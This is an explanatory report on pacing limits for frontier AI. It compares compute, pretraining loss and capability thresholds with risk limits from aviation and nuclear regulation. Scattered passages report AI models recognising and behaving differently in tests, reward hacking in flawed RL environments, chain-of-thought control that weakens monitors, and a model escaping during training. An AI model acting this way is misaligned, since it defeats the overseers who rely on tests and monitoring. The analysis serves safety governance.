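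Both figures have become outdated quickly because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, training a model as good as one that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in October 2023 would have taken about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> by June 2026, which is below the European threshold. If the halving time were 14 months, it would have taken about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

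In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, many of them far less. They included models that advanced the state of the art, according to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The claim comes from Anthropic alone, but Ho's estimate makes it plausible. A company could then release one of the most capable models in the world without California requiring a safety report on it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This would close the gap until the same halving reopened it.

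Compute thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses at run time, after training. Reasoning models use this computation to work through a problem step by step before answering, and they often do better the longer they work. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws around the world largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning. GPT-5 soon supported the warning, using less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On the earlier trend, it would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

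Caputo also thought that progress in pretraining might be stalling, but the loss values published in late 2026 are evidence against that. Compute thresholds have failed anyway, because pretraining improved without needing runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Compute may still work as a proxy if the limit covers a whole company instead of a single training run. Developers need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting all the compute a company uses to make its AI more capable, but not what it uses for safety research or serving customers. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count some harmless work than miss work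 that speeds up progress. Inspectors would have to judge the purpose of thousands of jobs, which is much harder than adding up the compute used in one training run.

### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next token. To measure how well it has learned, developers give it text it has not trained on and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

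loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The logarithms add up to −4.61, so the loss is 1.15. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here 3.2, which means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

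Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the company's loss values on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The middle column of the table converts them into the typical probability a model assigned to the right token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
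| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

On this measure, the first ChatGPT and a machine that solves open problems in mathematics are within ten percentage points of each other, so a difference of a few hundredths in the loss matters a great deal.

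Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

Pretraining loss is a single number that reflects a wide range of abilities, including some that nobody has written a test for yet. It stays useful even when models get nearly everything right on older tests. Developers can also measure it before RL begins, which matters because a model can escape during training, as one did at OpenAI in September.

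Pachocki gets the window of 0.68 to 0.70 by extrapolating from recent progress, and he stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He forecasts that something new will appear in that window, but he does not claim to know the critical level at which the danger starts. His evidence is closer to the evidence for the first 2 °C proposals than to the evidence for a critical load.

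### How soon models could reach the window

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, analysed the thirteen values two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes a fit with two straight lines, in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI's most recent internal model was at 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心. At the faster rate, a successor would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, it would reach 0.70 in one and a half years and 0.68 in two and a half. If the acceleration is real and continues, developers have only months to agree on a limit at the top of the window and then build the monitoring that would let them go beyond it.

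The acceleration may be partly an illusion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he notes that OpenAI has admitted to having little unseen text to test on. He also says the graph may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. That change came too early to explain the bend in 2026.

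According to 机器之心, METR's analysis also found that improvement in scores on a broad index of AI capability sped up much less than improvement in loss. The relationship between loss and capability therefore isn't stable, which is awkward for a limit stated in units of loss. A 0.03 drop in loss in 2026 may not bring the same gain in capability as it did in 2023.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

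Pachocki concedes that companies test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. OpenAI tested on its internal code, which outsiders can't see. Even on the same text, the loss per token depends on how each company divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 200 in both cases. If the first company divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their losses are 0.80 and 1.00. The first model would appear to be on the verge of transformative abilities and the second no better than GPT-3.5.

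Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this part of the problem. The choice of text is harder, because a company that has trained heavily on code will do better on a test made of code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites the head of Microsoft AI, who objects that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind, who point out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. The second point matters less here, because a limit concerns what a model can do, and an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

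Initially, each company could commit to a limit measured on its own scale. Mowshowitz thinks the change from one model to the next within a company matters most at first. With separate scales, it would be hard to tell whether two companies had accepted equally strict limits, and each would have reason to suspect the other of choosing the easier one.

Pachocki also concedes that loss has an unknown floor. It can't fall to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the reducible loss if the floor were 0.60, but less than a quarter if it were 0.40. He expects small reductions near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. METR's comparison with the capability index does not show this yet, although the index might lag.

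He also concedes that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it leaves out progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz thinks that, because of this omission, loss misses at least half of what matters. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, differed little in loss, although the later model was far more capable.

OpenAI made the idea company policy in a statement of 30 November. It wants evolving limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each threshold. It calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. Because models have become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, it wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitoring. It does not give a number for that threshold.

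### Anthropic's reply

The most detailed objections came from Anthropic, a competitor that also wants limits. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, where it stayed until early 2025. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released at the time, and 0.225 for an internal model from November 2026. These values are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so people can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

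Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses everything that RL adds. To show how much that is, he set the loss of several models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Loss, on its developer's scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
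| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. This is strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone. But o3 had intensive training in reasoning, and GPT-4.5 might well have scored higher than o3 if OpenAI had given it the same training. Pachocki can reasonably reply that loss measures what a model could become, and that a limit should take this into account before anyone builds it.

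Kaplan's next objection is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer could change how training winds down, add other objectives to next-token prediction, or let the test text's format diverge from the training text's. Each would make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. He argues that understating a capability score would require either making the product worse or telling a lie that auditors might catch.

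This is right about loss but overrates capability tests. A developer can understate a score by putting little effort into the test, giving the model fewer tools or less time than a determined user would. Doing so doesn't make the product worse, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary haste.

Finally, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more RL, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model earns rewards. One badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score by any means. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

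Kaplan supports this with four models from the same generation that went through RL together. An automated audit scored their misalignment, where lower is better, at 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 (the smallest), 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (the largest). He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. The models also differ in pretraining, so the comparison suggests that a stronger base does no harm, but it doesn't show what happens when developers take a small model and greatly increase the RL, which is the outcome he warns about.

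There is also evidence on the other side, some of which Kaplan acknowledges. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor can learn less from their chains of thought. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, but this is a hope, and it is the main point on which he and Pachocki disagree.

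Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other kinds of measurement: general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research while people remain involved. He also wants outside evaluators inside the companies, and a pause of some days between the end of a model's training and its use in developing more capable AI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* presents his proposal as an alternative to a single loss threshold. Several measurements probably describe the risk better than any one number, but they are harder to agree on because companies would have to settle several thresholds and decide what to do when the measurements conflict.

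### Capability thresholds

AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Each threshold describes an ability in words and specifies the safeguards or kind of halt required once a model has it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for each of several kinds of danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" level if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

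Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic long used a threshold that a model would cross if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

These descriptions are much closer to harm than a number of operations, but they aren't measurements. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they work backwards from the harm. They list the steps an attacker would need, choose those where a model's help might be decisive, and write safer tasks that require similar skills. Then they try to set a threshold score low enough that any dangerous model would exceed it. A model that scores below the threshold is probably safe in that respect, but a score above it doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous.

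Testing for something easier than the dangerous task leaves a safety margin, because a model should pass the test before it can do the task. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not confirmed this. As models improve and pass the easier tests, developers have to choose between expensive precautions and harder tests that leave a smaller margin.

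The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Kaplan favours, estimates a difficulty for every test and a capability for every model. This puts scores from different tests on one scale, so models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. The index doesn't measure danger, however, and a score of 180 can't be linked to harm until someone has shown what models at that score can do.

### Why tests can understate ability

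A capability test shows only what a model did with the prompts, tools and running time the testers gave it. Users may later find better prompts, connect the model to other software or let it run for longer. A developer who wants a fair upper estimate of the model's capability must therefore try as hard as the most capable user would, usually within a few weeks.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI compared how often six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar real work by its programming agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, they identified the situation as a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of real ones. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent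 of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions.

The tests matched real cases only approximately, and the study measured behaviour, not ability. The tests made the models look less safe than they were. But if results depend this much on what a model infers about a test's purpose, a test of dangerous skills could also underestimate those skills. OpenAI reports that models get better at detecting tests with each generation, so an evaluation that worked last year may not work on the next model.

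Even honest test results are imprecise. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The model could do some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. A developer who wanted to be confident of keeping a promise to stay below 66 hours would have had to stop at a model with an estimate of 12 hours.

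Combining many tests reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a nearly 7-point range from 151.5 to 158.4. On Anthropic's version of the index, about 7 points separate its best released model from its best internal one. If the uncertainty is similar there, the range for a single model's score could be about as wide as a generation of progress.

### Evaluation intervals as safety margins

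Testing takes weeks while training continues, so a model can pass a threshold between two rounds of tests. The first company frameworks addressed this with calculated safety margins. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests every time effective compute had grown fourfold, and stated the aim of designing the tests to trigger at one sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute.

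Effective compute gives a model credit for better methods. If a new method needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to reach a loss that used to take 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Suppose that danger begins at an effective compute of 100 units. The tests then respond at 16.7. In the worst case, a model is just below 16.7 at one round of tests and gets a clean result. By the next round it has grown to 67, the tests respond, and there is still room for another factor of 1.5 while evaluators finish their work:

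room left = margin of the tests / growth between tests = 6 / 4 = 1.5

If effective compute doubled every four months, that room would last about ten weeks. Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, so the tests would have needed to give a warning at less than one sixth of the dangerous level to leave any room at all. Both companies also set a maximum interval of three months (for DeepMind, three months of fine-tuning progress), because a model can improve after pretraining without a rise in effective compute.

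The arithmetic was sound, but nobody could check the factor of six, because evaluators would have to know the dangerous level to know that a test responds at one sixth of it. Developers also estimated effective compute largely from loss, so effective compute had the same limitation for RL that Kaplan describes.

Both companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. Anthropic first lengthened the time interval to six months of accumulated improvements and kept the fourfold rule as an alternative trigger. Since February 2026, its policy has centred on Risk Reports, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision calls for regular testing and an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The threshold still provides a margin, but the revision does not fix its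 size.

Testing at fixed calendar intervals is simpler, but the margin shrinks when progress accelerates. If effective compute doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months. If it doubles every two months, it grows eightfold, which is more than the whole margin of 2023. Testing each time effective compute grows by a set multiple adjusts for this automatically. Kaplan wants a pause before a new model helps to develop the next one, which addresses the same problem by stopping the growth until the tests are done.

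### Who can check the measurement

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models stronger than any they had released. Outsiders who test only released models therefore measure frontier capabilities late. Both companies have promised to let in independent evaluators, but the first attempt quickly had problems.

Any limit on loss or capability would depend on outside evaluators' access to models and their training, and OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. The company announced on 16 November that four organisations would work inside it, including Apollo Research, which is to check whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that Apollo's access covered only part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research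 en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research director, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest RL run so far, with transcripts, monitoring tools and staff contacts, and could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to judge who is right.

The three proxies have different enough weaknesses that regulators and companies could use them together. They could use compute to identify which developers to watch, loss to judge when a new model needs testing before RL begins, and capability results to decide whether to continue, though someone would still have to choose the level at which to stop.

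| Proxy | How early developers know it | Closeness to harm | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Distant. The same compute produces a more capable model each year, and reasoning at run time doesn't count. | Fairly easy for one large run, from chips, electricity and cloud records. Harder for a company's total spending on capabilities. |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining, before RL | Intermediate. It reflects the general ability of the base model but misses what RL adds. | Hard. Outsiders need the base model and a common text that no company has trained on, and developers can worsen the number cheaply. |
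| Capability | After training, or at pauses during it | Closest, though harm also depends on users and defences. | Hard. Outsiders need broad access, and results vary with effort, chance and whether the model detects the test. |

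## How much risk is acceptable: figures from other industries and from AI policy

Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before choosing the level at which AI developers must stop. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear power stations and chemical plants decided this decades ago by setting risk thresholds, which limit the probability of harm of a given severity. AI laws and company policies mostly describe how severe the harm would have to be, but don't limit its probability.

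### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely to happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

Aviation authorities derived the figure from accident records. Airliners at the time had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited all system failures together to one serious accident per ten million flight-hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures that could each destroy it, and divided the limit equally among them, which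 gave one in a billion per flight-hour for each. European certification guidance describes the assumption of a hundred failures as arbitrary.

One in a billion is therefore the allowance for a single type of failure. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and uses up the allowance for all types combined has a 3 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic system failure each year, which sounds much less strict. The meaning of a limit for AI would also depend heavily on its unit. If people hold a billion conversations a day with a chatbot, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per conversation means about one disaster a day.

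No manufacturer can test an aircraft long enough to confirm such a rate. Engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that one happens less than once in a billion hours. Instead, they measure how often components fail and multiply the results. If a component fails once in 100,000 hours and has an equally reliable backup, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

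The multiplication is valid only if nothing disables both components at once. The wider safety analysis also depends on how people respond. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would correct a malfunction of its flight-control software within seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

### Nuclear limits in Britain and the United States

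Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and considers a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

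Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 chance of death a year. Over 40 years, that is two expected deaths. A new cooling system would halve the risk, preventing one expected death. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million and regards costs as grossly disproportionate above three times the benefit, the operator must install the system if it costs less than £6 million, but may leave the risk as it is if the system costs £10 million.

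The ALARP rule requires operators to keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable, even after a plant has met the upper limit. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues say the rule is vague and can stifle innovation. Operators must also estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk, which is easier for a cooling system than for a safety filter on a language model.

When British officials set the nuclear limits, they considered everyday risks that people accept, such as driving. In the 1980s, road accidents killed roughly 1 in 10,000 people in Britain each year, about the same as the upper limit. The comparison is imperfect because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it directly, while people near a power station may have had no say.

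Under safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to either the risk of accidental death or the risk of dying of cancer that people nearby already face. At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the goals amount to roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. The NRC uses them mainly to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

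Nuclear engineers also have to calculate the probability of severe accidents from the failure rates of parts. The NRC's supporting target is at most one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total, so that rate would mean two such accidents. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This is only a rough check, because the target applies to American plants and a single tsunami caused three of the five. But the tsunami knocked out main and backup equipment at several reactors together, which is the kind of failure such calculations can miss.

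### Lower probabilities for larger disasters

The limits for individuals don't distinguish between a hundred accidents that kill one person each and one accident that kills a hundred. Many regulators therefore set a further limit that becomes stricter as the number of deaths rises. They draw it on an F/N diagram, where *N* is a number of deaths and *F* is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people:

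*F* = *k* / *N*<sup>*a*</sup>

Both scales are logarithmic, so the limit is a straight line with a slope of −*a*, and *k* sets its height. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A line through that point has *k* = 0.01 if the slope is −1, and *k* = 0.5 if the slope is −2.

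| Deaths (*N*) | Highest yearly chance, slope −1 | *N* × *F* | Highest yearly chance, slope −2 | *N* × *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 50 million | 0.0001 |
| 5 million | 1 in 500 million | 0.01 | 1 in 50 trillion | 0.0000001 |

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely, so every death carries the same weight. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times less likely. The argument for the steeper line is that a disaster killing 5,000 people at once can overwhelm hospitals and do lasting damage to a society, while a hundred smaller accidents spread over many years would not.

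The steeper line can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a company can choose between a design with a 1 in 6,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people and one with a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing 5,000. The first has an average of 0.0083 expected deaths a year and the second 0.005. Both designs meet the limit with a slope of −1, but a slope of −2 rules out the second, even though it would kill fewer people on average.

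Regulators did not draw these lines for harm on the scale that some people fear from AI. If we extend them to the deaths of all 8 billion people, they allow a chance of at most 1 in 800 billion a year with a slope of −1, or about 1 in 130 billion billion a year with a slope of −2, and nobody could show that an activity meets either limit.

Even for ordinary industrial disasters, regulators disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. For the transport of dangerous goods, a British body considered a chance above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office sets that limit at 1 in a billion.

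Some of this gap may reflect how much each limit covers. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three rocket launch hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total. For AI, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year per model would allow a total risk of about 1 in 100 a year if companies were running a hundred models.

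Most regulators seem to have copied their numbers from other industries or countries, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits. Shipping regulators did compare them. They used aviation to estimate how much benefit should accompany each expected death, and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this approach would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

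### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose a way to use such limits even though nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. A regulator or company first sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI capability to that harm, and look for the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. This becomes the capability threshold. When the company decides whether to train or release a model, it relies mainly on tests of what the model can do.

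Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts expect five groups to attempt such an attack each year and one in five of them to use this model. Without it, each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If *p* is the chance of success with the model's help, then

added risk = 5 × 0.2 × (*p* − 0.0001)

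The added risk reaches the limit when *p* is 0.0002, so the capability threshold is the point where the model would double a group's chance of success. If safeguards stop nine out of ten groups from using the model, the company can continue until the model would multiply that chance by eleven.

The analysts have to guess how many groups there are, what share of them would use the model, and how much it would help them. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product of the three is uncertain by a factor of about seven in either direction.

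Because of such errors, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them automatically. When an estimate exceeds the limit, a company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator. But a capability threshold derived from a poor risk estimate is no more accurate than the estimate. The procedure mainly makes people estimate the risk earlier, so they can discuss the estimate before a finished model is waiting for release.

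This timing supports one of their better arguments for risk thresholds. A company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes that decision harder. A limit also gives people a reason to act on risk estimates that they might otherwise ignore. It refers directly to the harm that society wants to avoid, and it leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards. Measuring different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, helps a company avoid spending heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone could provide this last benefit.

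Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk thresholds is that there is little data on AI accidents, so analysts must rely on models and expert judgement. Companies know what their systems can do, while governments know more about possible attackers, and neither can make a good estimate alone. Like electricity, AI has countless uses, and its developers can't foresee or answer for all of them, so a regulator would have to specify which harms count. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held responsible.

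A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to underestimate risk, so motivated reasoning may only shift from deciding what is acceptable to estimating the probability. Outside assessors would help, as would asking different experts to estimate separate steps without seeing the total. Finally, any limit requires difficult value judgements, such as how much future generations count. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

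### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed by Malcolm Murray and colleagues. Analysts divide an attack into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They use models' test scores to judge how much AI would help an attacker at each step, and combine the results statistically. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyber risk. Ziosi and colleagues think risk modelling for AI is at an early stage, and warn that a single score can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

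A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to the estimates needed to set risk thresholds. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent.

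The experts' estimate of the increase without safeguards is 1.2 percentage points, or about 1 in 83 a year. For 100,000 deaths, the HSE line with a slope of −1 would allow an industrial site a chance of 1 in 10 million a year. That limit applies to a single site, while the experts' estimate covers all AI models worldwide. But the estimate is about 120,000 times higher than the limit, so even a society that tolerated a thousand times more risk from AI than from a chemical plant would have to reject the risk. An estimate this far above the limit can be useful even if it is very rough.

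The experts could be wrong by more than that. Most of them expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in tests by April 2025. That forecast was much easier to check than an estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic.

Estimates for AI as a whole vary more. In the same institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with strong records. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 per cent, and the average was about three times as high because some gave very high figures. People dispute whether such probabilities mean anything. Taken at face value, even 0.38 per cent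 by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, far above any limit in the table for a disaster that kills millions.

### Cautious thresholds without probabilities

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend setting thresholds without waiting for reliable probabilities. The thresholds should be "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety. Their recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals.

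"Substantial" here means more than detectable but less than severe, and the gap between substantial and severe is the safety margin. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold about halfway to a human expert's ability. They also want some thresholds set as if the model had no safeguards, because users can often get around them.

To deal with measurement error, a developer can check whether the average measured effect of the model is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of its uncertainty range is. Suppose the threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points in the success rate on a safe substitute task. In a trial, 20 of 100 volunteers succeed without the model, and 25 of another 100 succeed with it. The average effect is 5 points, so the model passes the first test. But the 95 per cent uncertainty range extends to about 17 points, so it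 fails the second. With the same success rates, the developer would need about 530 people in each group for the model to pass the second test.

The second test is safer because a small or careless study can't clear a model. Toxicologists use the same principle when they start from the lower end of the range for a harmful dose. But Raman and colleagues do not say how large an effect is acceptable, and their examples of more precise thresholds leave the percentages as *x*, *y* and *z*.

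The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also does not set a number for acceptable risk. Companies that sign it must define criteria for accepting a risk and include a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin must allow for later improvements in a model's abilities, for tests that did not reveal everything the model could do, and for safeguards that users might disable. A company can describe a risk in words, such as "moderate", or as a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros.

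These are sensible reasons for a margin, but they don't determine its size. The fisheries formula leaves a 5 per cent chance that the stock is below the critical level, whereas two AI companies could both comply with the Code and leave very different levels of risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often include no margin.

### What experts want and what companies have promised

Experts agree more about who should set thresholds than about where to set them. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society about 98 statements, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose when a model exceeds one. They also expected conflicts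 of interest to distort the process.

The participants did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold or how many levels there should be. None of the statements included an acceptable probability, so the survey can't show whether experts would accept 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Schuett and colleagues point out that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They collected the answers in September and October 2024, before many companies had published safety frameworks.

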